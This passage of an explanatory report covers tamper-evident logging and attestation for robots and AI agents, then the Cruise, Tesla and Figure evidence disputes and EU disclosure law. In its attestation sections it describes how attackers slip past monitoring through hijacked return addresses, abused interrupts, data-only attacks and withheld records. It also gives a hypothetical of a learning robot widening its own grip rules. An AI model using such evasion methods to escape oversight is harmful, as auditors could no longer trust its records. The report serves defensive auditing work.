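Suppose the second grip hurt someone and the maker changes its logged force from 21 newtons to 14. The second hash should now be 78, because 7 × 32 + 11 × 14 = 378, so the stored 55 reveals the change. If the maker replaces 55 with 78, the third hash no longer matches. It should be 89, because 7 × 78 + 11 × 13 = 689, but the log still has 28.

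The maker can correct that too. The rebuilt chain of 32, 78 and 89 is consistent, so an auditor who sees only that chain can't tell it is false.

To prevent this, the robot can send its latest hash to an outside party, such as an insurer, as soon as it records the third grip. The insurer then holds the number 28, so a chain that ends in 89 won't match it. The insurer doesn't need to see the log, but it could work out the grip force by trying every plausible value until one produced the right hash. The recorder should therefore add a secret random number to each entry.

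With two digits, a false entry of 121 newtons would also give 55. A modern hash such as SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and nobody has found two inputs that produce the same hash.

The deposit protects only what the robot recorded before the deposit was made. If the robot deposits a hash every hour on the hour and hurts someone at 14:05, the maker has until 15:00 to rewrite everything recorded since 14:00. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) acknowledges the same limit for its log of the actions of AI software agents. Once an intruder controls the machine, the system can protect older entries but can't guarantee that new ones are true.

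Their recorder took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Logging all 1,000 actuator commands that Figure's robot sends each second would use about 5% of one processor core's time and produce 44 GB a day, so a robot would probably have to chain summaries instead. The researchers estimated from 100 trial deposits on a public blockchain's test network that 1,000 deposits would cost $2.30. At that price, one deposit a minute would cost about $3.30 a day.

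With a blockchain, the parties to a dispute don't have to agree beforehand on whom to trust. It also makes it harder for a maker to keep two chains and show one to the insurer and the other to a regulator. If the parties have already agreed on an auditor, Bindschaedler and colleagues think a simpler service may be better.

### Signatures, timestamps and missing entries

Because a hash doesn't show which robot produced it, the robot can add a digital signature, which it computes with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. To get a trusted timestamp, the robot sends its hash to a timestamping service, which attaches the date and time and signs both the hash and the timestamp.

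A timestamp proves that a record existed by a certain time, but the record could be much older. To show that it isn't, the robot can include a random number that an auditor published that morning. Nobody could have known the number earlier, so the robot must have finished the record between the publication and the timestamp.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) combines signatures, timestamps and an append-only log for software agents. The system rejected all three kinds of tampering it was tested against. But whoever controls the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it. If a maker keeps copies of its robots' keys, a valid signature proves only that the robot or the maker signed the record.

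An event that was never recorded is harder to detect than one that was deleted from the log. Numbering the entries exposes a deletion, because entry 40 will be missing between 39 and 41, but an unrecorded event never gets a number and so leaves no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude this problem from their goals. In ten test scenarios, NovaFabric recorded every expected call to a model or outside tool, but covered only about 65% of the evidence streams that the scenarios had declared.

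An auditor can find such omissions by comparing the log with something the recorder doesn't control, such as the owner's router or a force sensor in a cup. If the sensor registers four grips and the log contains only three, the log is missing a grip.

### When one component blames another

A robot's components can check one another in a similar way. Suppose a robot crushes a child's fingers. According to the camera's log, the camera sent a clear picture of the hand, but according to the log of the computer running the policy, no picture arrived. If different companies made the two parts, each has a reason to blame the other.

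Signed receipts can settle most of this. The camera numbers each picture, signs its hash, and sends the number and signed hash with the picture. The computer replies with a signed receipt that contains the same number and hash. Each component stores the other's signature.

If the computer's maker later denies that picture 4,017 arrived, the camera's maker can produce the receipt. If the camera's maker substitutes a clearer picture, its hash won't match. The computer could refuse to send receipts, but the camera can raise an alarm at the first missing one, which would limit the dispute to a fraction of a second of pictures instead of the whole day's.

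Receipts fail if both components record the same false information. A company that makes the whole robot controls both logs, so receipts are most useful between systems controlled by separate organisations, such as a hospital's lift and a delivery robot that sends it orders. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder has a similar feature. When one agent hands a task to another, the second agent's log stores the first agent's identity and the hash of the matching entry in the first agent's log, so an investigator can follow the request across both companies.

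### Asking a robot which software it has

An auditor also needs to know which program wrote the log. Remote attestation lets the robot answer that question with evidence. Caulfield, Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *SpecCFA*, describe the exchange in four steps:

1. The auditor sends the robot a challenge, which is a new random number.
2. A protected part of the robot's processor computes a hash from the stored program and the challenge.
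3. The robot returns the result, authenticated with a secret key that its ordinary software can't read.
4. The auditor compares the reply with the one that the approved version should give.

Without a new challenge each time, an altered robot could repeat an answer it gave before the alteration. The auditor also has to know which key belongs to which robot. Otherwise an altered robot could pass the challenge to an unaltered one and return that robot's reply.

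The value of the comparison depends on where the approved hash came from. If the maker supplies it, a match shows only that the robot contains what the maker says it contains. An auditor who has inspected the source code, turned it into a program file and computed the hash from that file can use a match to confirm that the robot contains the code they inspected.

Researchers usually design attestation to catch malicious software from outside, and assume that nobody tampers with the hardware. But a robot's maker chooses the processor, may install the code in its protected part and may know the secret key. Attestation is therefore more reliable for detecting tampering by an intruder than by the maker. An auditor can reduce this weakness by insisting on keys issued by the chip company and by opening a purchased robot to check how the maker wired the chip.

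A humanoid contains many processors. A correct answer from the main computer doesn't verify the controllers in the hands or the server that turns a spoken request into a goal.

### From the stored program to the path it took

A program can pass this check and still do something its programmers never intended. If it contains a memory error, an attacker can send it data that overwrites the address of the next instruction. The attacker can then make the processor run fragments of the approved program in a new order. The stored file doesn't change, so its hash still matches.

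Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, proposed control-flow attestation to catch this. It records the path that the processor takes through the program. The researchers divide the program into numbered blocks and update a hash whenever the processor moves from one block to the next:

Hᵢ = H(Hᵢ₋₁, Nᵢ),

where Nᵢ is the number of the block it has just left. At the end, the protected part of the processor signs the final hash together with the auditor's challenge.

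Suppose a care robot can open a medicine cabinet. Block 1 reads the request, block 2 checks the code that the person entered, block 3 opens the cabinet and block 4 refuses. The toy hash from the grip log gives these results if the block number takes the place of the grip force:

| Path | Hashes along the way | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 11, 99, 26 | The code was accepted |
| 1, 2, 4 | 11, 99, 37 | The code was refused |
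| 1, 3 | 11, 10 | The robot skipped the check |

The auditor works out in advance that the only allowed results are 26 and 37, so a result of 10 reveals the attack. An attacker might instead change the stored result of the check from "wrong" to "right". The robot then takes the permitted path and returns 26, and the auditor can detect the fraud only if they know that nobody entered the right code.

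Listing the allowed results soon becomes impractical. Twenty yes-or-no decisions in a row allow about a million paths, and a loop gives a different hash for every number of repetitions. Abera and colleagues treat each loop as a separate small program to limit the number of results to list. They tested C-FLAT on a syringe pump whose program has only about 13,000 instructions.

Newer methods often send the full path the program took instead of a single hash, which makes the record easier to check but much longer. Caulfield and colleagues shorten it by letting the auditor specify sequences of blocks that the program is likely to repeat. If the auditor expects the blocks A, B, D and G in that order, the device can write a single symbol for all four. They also point out that a compromised device could withhold a record that reveals the compromise. Some designs therefore have the protected hardware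 send the record.

C-FLAT doesn't detect attacks that change a program's data without changing its execution path. Its designers give the example of an attacker who makes a program send a secret key over a network instead of the data it normally sends. The program executes exactly the same instructions in both cases.

This exclusion matters a great deal for learned policies. A neural network mostly performs the same operations in the same order, whatever the camera shows. Its choice between the cup and the letters depends on the values in those operations, so the execution path would look much the same in both cases. The path would also look the same if an attacker had altered the weights in memory. Control-flow attestation is more useful for the ordinary code around the policy, such as the code that limits grip force or switches on the microphone.

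### What recording does to a moving machine

A robot has to react on time, and recording the execution path of its software takes time. Interrupts make this harder. When an urgent signal arrives, such as one from a contact sensor, the processor pauses its current program, handles the signal and then resumes.

In *ISC-FLAT*, Joia Neto and De Oliveira Nunes (2023) show how an attacker can exploit the pause. In one example, a program pauses at memory address 400. The attacker changes the return address, so the program resumes at 500 and skips the instructions in between, which might include a check on grip force. The program still reaches the same recording points in the same order, so the auditor sees a normal path.

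Earlier methods avoided this by switching interrupts off, but many machines need them on. ISC-FLAT puts a small dispatcher in the protected part of the processor. It saves the program's state before an interrupt and checks afterwards that the program resumes where it stopped. The researchers built it on an ordinary ARM microcontroller and call the extra running time minimal, but they compared it with an earlier form of control-flow attestation, so that figure leaves out the time spent recording the program's path.

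In *ARI*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how much recording a drone's flight software slows it down. The software made more than 3.1 million jumps between blocks of code every second. Recording all of them by existing methods increased running time by 522%, and the drone could no longer fly.

Suppose a humanoid's balance controller has one millisecond for each update and normally needs half of it. A 522% increase would raise the calculation time to 3.1 milliseconds, so the robot would probably fall over.

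ARI records less. It divides the software into isolated compartments and records every step only in the critical ones, such as the code that keeps the drone level. For the rest, it records when the program enters or leaves a compartment. It also records critical variables and timing. With the levelling code marked as critical, running time rose by 10.7% or 17.2%, depending on how the researchers divided the software. With the 17.2% increase, the balance calculation in the example would take 0.59 milliseconds and still finish in time.

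Wang and colleagues report that none of the drone's 22 tasks exceeded its time limit, but they compared each task's average time with the limit, so they could have missed an occasional late run. For an hour's flight, the more demanding setting produced a 0.65 GB record, compared with 1.16 GB for a complete record, and checking the smaller one took about ten minutes.

The timing record can reveal attacks that leave the path intact. In one test, the researchers simulated jamming three of every four GPS messages. A minor task then finished early at irregular intervals, so the steering task started at irregular times, which can make a drone unstable. ARI's entry and exit times showed the irregularity.

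An auditor may care about only one result, such as a force reading. Proof of execution ties that result to the program that produced it. The device signs the program, its output and the auditor's challenge together, but only if the program ran from start to finish without interference. Older versions of this method suspend everything else on the processor while the program runs. If a reading took 5 milliseconds, a balance controller on the same processor would miss about five updates.

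Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2025), in *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems*, remove this restriction by letting urgent tasks interrupt the program while the protected part of the processor checks for any change to its code, data or sensor settings. The report also has to show where the program paused and for how long, because a force reading that arrives late can be as misleading as a false one. Their prototype works with unmodified FreeRTOS, a common operating system for small devices, and they describe the overhead as modest.

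ISC-FLAT and this prototype both run on small single-core processors. Such a chip might control a robot's hand, but a humanoid's policy runs on a far more complex computer, and neither experiment shows how much overhead the recording would add there.

Another weakness is that a remote auditor usually finds an attack only after it has happened. *ARTO* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) addresses this by doing part of the checking on the machine while it runs and leaving the complete check to the auditor. In tests on autopilots for robotic vehicles, it stayed within the real-time limits.

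### Evidence that comes too late

Delays in checking matter most when a machine needs permission to act. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) studies an emergency vehicle that requests a green light at a junction. A roadside computer decides whether to grant it, and a separate verifier regularly checks that nobody has tampered with the computer. The study used simulated traffic and real security hardware.

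The vehicle's distance divided by its speed gives the time budget D. The request arrives at time tᵣ, the decision comes at t_d, and the latest evidence about the computer dates from tₐ. The evidence may be at most F old. Two margins must not be negative:

response margin = D − (t_d − tᵣ)

freshness margin = F − (t_d − tₐ)

Suppose the vehicle is 200 metres away and travels at 20 metres per second, so D is 10 seconds. With an age limit of 15 seconds, three invented requests would turn out as follows:

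| Age of evidence at the request | Time to decide | Response margin | Freshness margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1 s | 9 s | 11 s | Permit |
| 14.5 s | 1 s | 9 s | −0.5 s | Refuse, evidence too old |
| 1 s | 11 s | −1 s | 3 s | Refuse, decision too late |

The remaining result is a refusal because the evidence shows tampering. An ordinary yes-or-no check would not distinguish between these refusals, and it might accept the second request because the previous check had passed.

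A model that left out the security hardware would have permitted every request in the tested range of distances, speeds and evidence ages. With the measured delays, the system could permit only about three quarters of them, and the rest failed because the evidence was too old. Changing how often the verifier checks the computer, within the allowed range, had about as much effect as a fivefold change in decision delays, and an operator can change that setting without buying new hardware.

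The researchers set the age limit equal to the time budget. A late decision therefore always counts as stale too, so lateness could never be the reported reason for a refusal in their experiment. In the table, an age limit of 10 seconds would change the third freshness margin from 3 to −2. The budget is also generous because it allows no time for the traffic lights to change.

A hospital robot that sends a request to open a door would raise the same questions, but the hospital would have to set its own limits. For example, ten-second-old evidence may be recent enough for a slow robot at a store room but too old for one moving quickly towards a patient.

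### What a valid reply leaves open

Suppose a robot squeezes a cup with 21 newtons of force and its attestation report is valid. The report is evidence that the approved program ran. It doesn't show that the program's inputs were accurate or that its behaviour was acceptable, each of which needs separate evidence.

Proof of execution protects a reading only from the moment a sensor turns it into numbers. A dirty lens or a photograph held in front of the camera can still mislead an unaltered program, and a device with a bent force sensor will sign the wrong force. Wang and colleagues say that ARI's records can help reveal inconsistencies in sensor data but can't confirm that someone has attacked a sensor. Readings from an independent camera or force sensor would be better evidence.

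Whether the behaviour was acceptable depends on what the approved program does. Volkswagen's diesel cars would have passed attestation if the approved version had contained the cheating software. Similarly, the robot's approved policy may grip too hard in poor light. Attestation would then help the auditor establish that other robots running the same version share the fault, and that the maker can't blame it on an intruder's software.

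### Robots that keep learning

If a robot learns from its work, its weights change and so does their hash. A robot that passed attestation on Monday could fail on Tuesday because it learned overnight how to fold towels. Someone would have to approve each new version, or the auditor would have to ignore the mismatch.

*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) suggests tying the robot's identity to a fixed contract instead. The contract lists what the robot is for, what it must not do, which abilities and bodies it may have, and who may update it. The contract's hash is the robot's public identity. The robot can keep learning within the contract, and a signed log records what it learns. Any change that would widen the robot's authority needs the operator's signature and produces a new hash.

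For example, a robot may learn that a glass shelf bends and that it should grip objects on that shelf lower down. This fits within the contract. If the robot generalises the lesson to "override grip limits when uncertain", the new rule would extend what the robot may do, so the system should block the rule until the operator signs it.

A separate program enforces the contract by intercepting every action that the policy proposes and judging its effect. This is the weakest part of the proposal when applied to a physical robot. Suppose the contract allows the robot to use its camera to find its way but not to read letters. The motor command that turns its head towards a desk may be the same for either purpose, so the program would have to work out what the robot will do with the picture.

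Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if the checker judges effects correctly, and that checking open-ended actions remains unsolved. They have built a system called AEROS that carries out the steps, and they disclose their stake in it. But they tested the effect-tracing component only in a separate software environment.

Even if the checker works, an unchanged contract hash doesn't show how well the robot behaves within its authority. The robot could become clumsier every week and keep the same identity. The operator who signs the changes isn't an independent auditor, but a public log would at least show when someone widened the contract.

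Investigators would want the exact weights that the robot used at the time of an accident. The robot could log a hash of its weights after every change and keep the old versions. Thirty nightly versions of a policy the size of π0.5 would take up about 200 GB, or much less if the robot stored only the changes.

### Sealed records for weapons

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (May 2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann propose ways to enforce a treaty that would ban weapons from choosing and attacking targets on their own but allow remotely controlled ones. Inspectors can hardly expect to see the software in these weapons, and flipping a software switch might be enough to turn one type into the other. Gubrud and Altmann consider it virtually impossible to prove that software contains no autonomous option, so they propose checking afterwards whether a person ordered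 a particular attack.

The operator's console would record the commands, the pictures the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands and screen, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. A "glass box", a device whose hardware and software anyone may study, would compute a hash of this record and attach the time. The state would keep the record, and inspectors from the treaty organisation would regularly collect the hashes and times and store them without publishing them.

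A second glass box on the weapon would record each shot. The console would send its hash to this box immediately after the command. If the console's box records the command at 10:00:00 and the weapon's box records the shot at 10:00:01, the command could have caused the shot. If the shot came first, the command could not have caused it, provided the two clocks agree. After a suspicious attack, the treaty organisation could ask for the record, which would no longer match the hash if anyone had altered it.

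In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) argues that inspectors could verify human control of each use of force, even though verifying a ban on autonomous weapons as such may be impractical. Critics had said that states would never let inspectors read their military software, and that even well-documented code is hard to understand. Under Gubrud's proposal, a state would have to open its records only after a suspicious event or perhaps for a few random checks.

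This answers the objection about secrecy well, but it is less convincing against a state that makes a misleading record from the start. A computer could select the target and signal when the operator should press the button. The video would show a human hand, and the hash would match. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to judge the target without relying on a machine's assessment, but a hash can't show how anyone reached a decision. They also admit that it is hard to prove a command came from a particular person.

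A state could also use an unregistered weapon without a glass box, or claim to have lost the record. The proposal relies on inspections and national intelligence to reveal large secret programmes, but these might miss a small one. A treaty would also need a rule for missing records, because otherwise a state would be safer losing a record than handing over proof of a violation.

The times stored beside the hashes in the treaty organisation's database would show an intruder how often a state had used its weapons and when. This is slightly more than Gubrud and Altmann suggest. They say that the intruder would find only gibberish, which is true only of the hashes.

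A maker of household robots could use the same design for its remote operators, where far less is at stake. The operator's console and the robot would each seal a record of every session and deposit its hash with an outside body. An auditor could then look for sessions that only one of them had recorded. An owner who found the robot facing a desk could ask whether anyone had been connected at that moment.

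## What has happened when the maker held the evidence?

Deposited hashes and sealed session records are still mostly proposals. After an accident, investigators usually have to ask the maker for whatever the machine recorded. Public records of two disputes over automated cars show in detail how this can go wrong. A third dispute, over a humanoid, reached court in November 2025 and consisted of allegations and a denial.

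### The Cruise collision

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). It ran over the woman, stopped, and then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had told regulators. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise filed the lawyers' report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of its regulators (Cruise, 2024).

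The car recorded the accident well. Within seconds, Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona had a computer-generated video of the car's path. A 14-second camera clip followed within minutes, but it ended before the car moved again. The full 45-second video came from nine cameras, one of which showed the dragging.

According to Fortune (2024), the car's software misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision and therefore tried to pull over. According to notes Cruise staff prepared for a regulator, remote assistance had characterised it as a "minor collision", for which pulling over was the designed response. If the notes are right, remote staff contributed to the mistake, as they did when the Waymo car passed the school bus.

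Within hours, people at Cruise had worked out what had happened. The table shows what they had on 3 October and what outsiders, including the federal road-safety regulator (NHTSA), received.

| Time | Inside Cruise | Outside Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| 2:14 a.m. | The full video becomes available, but nobody gets an alert until 6:28 | – |
| 2:23 a.m. | The incident database holds photos of a trail of blood | – |
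| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer tells a chat channel with 77 members that the car appears to have moved with the woman underneath | – |
| 6:00 to 6:45 a.m. | Two meetings, one with over 100 people and one of senior leaders, discuss the dragging | Reporters go on hearing that the car stopped immediately |
| 10:30 a.m. | Staff brief NHTSA by video call | NHTSA hears nothing about the dragging |
| 1:40 p.m. | Staff send NHTSA the full video | NHTSA can see the dragging |
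| 2:37 p.m. | A paralegal files the first written report | The report omits the dragging |

The lawyers found no conclusive evidence that any employee knew about the dragging that night, although a contractor at the scene had some understanding of it. He had seen blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car stopped. Their evidence was incomplete. Cruise's database recorded who opened the incident page but not which photos they looked at. Two remote assistance operators had told a Cruise interviewer what they saw of the accident, but neither spoke to the lawyers.

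### What the regulators saw

Before the call with NHTSA, Cruise's deputy general counsel described the car's second movement as the "biggest issue candidly". The team decided to play the full video and answer any questions. But the presenter's home internet connection kept interrupting the video. He stopped it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Afterwards, staff marked the question about the car's movement "[Not discussed]" in their notes.

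The presenter also told NHTSA that both the remote staff and the car's sensors could detect a trapped pedestrian. He may have meant that they could do so after the car's final stop. Cruise later accepted in a legal agreement that the car had not detected the woman underneath it before it pulled forward.

Viewers might have missed the dragging even in a smooth video. According to a Cruise employee's notes of a later call with NHTSA, the car was moving at about 7.5 mph (11 feet per second). At that speed, 20 feet takes 1.8 seconds, or roughly twice as long if the car sped up from a standstill and braked again. A viewer would have had to catch those few seconds in one of nine pictures. A Cruise vice-president who showed the full video to the mayor's office said she did not notice the dragging herself.

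California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. The department said that the video it saw ended before the second movement, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise's staff said they had played the full video. The lawyers thought the evidence favoured the staff's account, but a forensic review could not establish which video the DMV had seen. The staff had played the video over a shared screen, so the DMV had no copy. If Cruise had sent the file, the DMV could have produced it, and its hash would have identified the version.

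Cruise employees also said that the city's police, fire and transport departments saw the full video without interruption that day and discussed the dragging, which is evidence against a plan to hide the dragging from every official. But senior leaders decided not to correct the company's public statement or show reporters the full video, and staff kept saying that the car had come to a complete stop immediately. They deleted that sentence from their script on 13 October, a week after Forbes had reported the dragging.

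The first two written reports omitted the dragging for a more ordinary reason. The paralegal who wrote the first one said he did not know about it, and the managers who approved the text did not add it. A week later he asked colleagues whether there was any news about the accident or the woman. One replied that there was none, meaning about her medical condition, but the paralegal thought the reply also covered the accident and told NHTSA there were no updates. Cruise's procedure required a supervisor's approval only if he thought something had changed, so nobody checked his conclusion. The third report, which a senior lawyer reviewed at GM's urging, included the dragging.

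### Penalties and the question of intent

Several authorities penalized Cruise. The CPUC opened proceedings, and Fortune (2024) reported that the company faced a possible $1.5 million fine over the alleged cover-up and had offered $75,000. NHTSA separately fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for its incomplete reports, according to the news article *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024).

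Cruise resolved the criminal case that November by agreeing to pay a $500,000 fine and entering a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors can revive the charge if the company breaks the terms.

In January 2024, Cruise's own lawyers concluded that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Ten months later, the company accepted responsibility for submitting a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. Neither account was tested at trial. They partly concern different acts, because Cruise's public summary tied the lawyers' conclusion to the spoken briefings of 3 October, while the criminal charge concerned the written report.

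The lawyers were not independent auditors either. They worked for both Cruise and GM and interviewed none of the regulators. Smith (2024), in a comment for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that the lawyers quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but included nothing about GM's. This gap matters because GM owned about 79% of Cruise and had pressed for the fuller third report.

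Cruise had evidence of the dragging all along. The car misread the accident, but Cruise's staff understood it by the next morning. They withheld the information from journalists and failed to explain it to some of the regulators. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video about 16 hours after the collision.

Sending the complete file to every regulator that morning would probably have prevented the dispute with the DMV, but it would not have prevented the false report to NHTSA, which Cruise filed an hour after the agency received the video. NHTSA's rules already required a description of what happened after the crash. To prevent the false report, it would have been more useful to have an engineer who had studied the recording write and sign that description.

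### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He looked away from the road to pick up his phone. The car hit and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood by their parked vehicle. Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla.

They wanted a file that Tesla calls a collision snapshot, which contained what the car's cameras had detected before the crash. In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Washington Post reporters Thadani and Siddiqui use court records to trace what happened to the file. Immediately after the crash, the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers, which confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice.

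About two months later, a police investigator took the computer that ran the car's central screen and the Autopilot computer, which held the marked copy, to a Tesla service centre. A technician gave him some data on a thumb drive and told him it was corrupted. The technician later stated that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data at the time of the inspection.

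An expert witness for the plaintiffs testified that switching on the Autopilot computer put the snapshot at risk. The contents of a file marked for deletion usually stay in place until the device reuses the space, but the computer starts automatic processes when it gets power, and these can include software updates.

Tesla said for years that it did not have the data. In 2024 the plaintiffs got the two computers back from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' specialist, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected strongly. After long negotiations, the two sides agreed to let him extract the data himself.

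That October he opened a forensic copy of the computer's contents on his laptop. Within minutes he found the key data, which had been marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. The search had taken five and a half years, although the police had had the computer almost from the beginning.

What happened to Tesla's own copy is less clear. Thadani and Siddiqui report that a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably deleted it from the central database, but that Tesla later told the court the data had been on its servers all along. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" and denied any impropriety, while the plaintiffs' lawyers called it intentional. Judge Beth Bloom did not find sufficient evidence of intent, but she ordered Tesla to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data.

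### One recording and two explanations

The recovered data show that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and that it planned a path straight through where the couple stood. The data did not settle who was to blame. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending, while Tesla argued that the same video proved he had time to react if he had been watching.

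At an assumed 60 mph, or 88 feet per second, the car would cover those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. A driver who looked up only when the car warned him would have very little time to react. But an attentive driver might have seen the end of the road before the software detected anything, so the snapshot can support both arguments.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share was $243 million, made up of $200 million in punitive damages and $43 million in compensation, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. By the end of the month Tesla had asked Bloom to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that the plaintiffs' lawyers had misled the jury by bringing up Elon Musk, as Condon (2025) reports in *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*. Tesla also planned to appeal.

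The missing data may have affected the award as much as the recovered data did. Tesla called the dispute over the data irrelevant in its motion, but an unnamed person familiar with the company's thinking told the reporters that the dispute had probably affected the verdict significantly. If so, producing the snapshot in 2019 might have helped Tesla as well as the family.

The data existed, but accessing them required either Tesla's help or a rare skill, and the plaintiffs at first thought the data were missing. The judge's finding leaves no basis for saying that Tesla deliberately withheld them.

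An independent forensic copy of the Autopilot computer, made in 2019 before anyone connected it to power, would have made the most difference, along with a tool from Tesla to read it. A copy alone may no longer be enough. Greentheonly said Tesla had since tightened access and he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today. If so, an investigator would need the cooperation of either the maker or an outside body that already held a share of the key.

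### From cars to humanoids

A humanoid that uploads its recordings and deletes the local copy would leave an injured owner in much the same position as the Benavides family. The Cruise collision shows that many people at the maker can know what happened while the official account remains wrong, so anyone auditing a connected robot should ask for internal messages as well as sensor data.

Two cases can't show how often makers lose or withhold evidence. Both became public because the evidence eventually came out. If a company deletes a file and it is never found, there may be no dispute to study.

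Homes also lack much of what helped these investigators. One Cruise engineer noted that even non-engineers could compare the video from before the impact with social media pictures of where the car stopped, and work out that it had dragged the woman. Inside a home, the robot may have made the only recording. The police stored the Tesla's computers for years, but the owner of a faulty robot may well send it, along with the evidence it holds, back to the maker for repair.

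A car can also treat almost any collision as a reason to save data. A humanoid touches people and objects all day, so it would have to tell harmful contact from normal contact, which Cruise's car failed to do even after running someone over. Engineers could explain why that car pulled over because they had designed it to look for a safe place to stop after a minor collision, but a learned policy may have no such rule.

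The money at stake also matters. A possible award of millions after a death can support years of litigation and a specialist's fees, but a family whose robot has broken a child's finger will probably give up much sooner.

### The Figure AI lawsuit

Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure, whose humanoids run the Helix networks, until the company dismissed him in September 2025. On 21 November he sued Figure in a federal court in California. He says the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025).

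Futurism quotes the complaint's claim that the company's F.02 robot moved at "super-human speed" in impact tests and that the impacts measured twenty times the threshold of pain. According to Robotics & Automation News (2025), the alleged forces were more than double those needed to break an adult's skull. The complaint also describes a malfunction in which a robot cut into a steel refrigerator door.

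Gizmodo reports that Gruendel claims he found no formal safety procedures, incident-reporting system or process for assessing the robots' risks in his first week at Figure. He says that the chief executive and the chief engineer at first approved his safety plan, which the company showed to prospective investors. He alleges that the company then "gutted" the plan in the month that the investment round closed. According to *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025), that round valued Figure at $39 billion.

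Figure told reporters that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were falsehoods it would discredit in court, as Thubron writes in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*. In November 2025 the case consisted of his complaint and this denial, and no court had made a finding on either.

It would therefore be too early to accuse Figure of withholding evidence. If the tests took place as Gruendel describes, the company probably has the measurements on file, and outsiders would need its consent or a court order to get them.

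### What an insider can reveal

A laboratory that obtained an F.02 could measure its impact forces without Gruendel's help. Repeating the tests independently is also the remedy most likely to settle the physical claim. The laboratory would have to use the same software version and speed settings as the original tests, since a later update could have made the robot gentler.

But the laboratory could not learn from the robot whether Figure had already run such a test, who had seen the results, or what the safety plan said before someone changed it. If a protective feature is missing, an inspection can't show whether nobody thought of it or a manager rejected it. An insider may know, and can tell an auditor which files to ask for. Such knowledge matters most for software doping, because its definition includes the maker's intention.

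The insider's account still needs checking. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Gruendel is seeking damages and Figure has a valuable business to protect. Accounts also differ on the size of the cut in the refrigerator door, which anyone with access to the door could measure. Thubron gives it as a quarter of an inch, while Robotics & Automation News gives its depth as three quarters of an inch.

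Documents from before the dispute would be stronger evidence than either side's memory. For the impact tests, an auditor would want the raw sensor readings, the robot's speed, and a record of what it struck. The auditor would also compare dated versions of the safety plan. Figure showed the plan to investors, so some of them may have kept a copy that the company can't alter.

Insiders often stay silent. More than 100 people at Cruise could have told NHTSA about the dragging before the 10:30 a.m. call on 3 October 2023. The first public report, three days later, relied on a local politician. One employee later texted another that "leaders have failed us", but the message became public only through the lawyers' report. A confidential line to the regulator might have brought the information out sooner, if employees had trusted it to protect their jobs.

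According to the law firm DDG, Gruendel's suit relies partly on a section of California's labour code that bars employers from retaliating against employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is evidence of a legal violation. Because the test is whether the belief was reasonable, he may not have to prove he was right about the robot. A jury could find that Figure dismissed him unlawfully without deciding whether an F.02 can fracture a skull, and a settlement could leave both questions open.

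## What must makers record and disclose by law?

Gruendel says he knows which tests Figure ran, so he can ask a court for the results. Someone injured by a household robot will rarely know what to ask for. What they can find out depends on which laws cover the robot and on whether the request comes from the owner, the injured person, a judge or a regulator.

Suppose a family in Munich buys a new humanoid in February 2027. In April it hands a cup to a visitor, closes its hand on her fingers and breaks one. Nobody films it, so the only recordings are on the robot and the maker's servers. Five European Union laws could bring out some of this evidence:

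| Law | Evidence | Who can get it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Act | Data that the robot generates in use | The owner | 12 September 2025 |
| Product Liability Directive | Relevant evidence that the maker holds | An injured person, through a court | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Records of software changes and safety decisions | National authorities | 20 January 2027 |
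| Cyber Resilience Act | Reports of exploited flaws and severe security incidents | Cybersecurity authorities | 11 September 2026, with most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | National authorities | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

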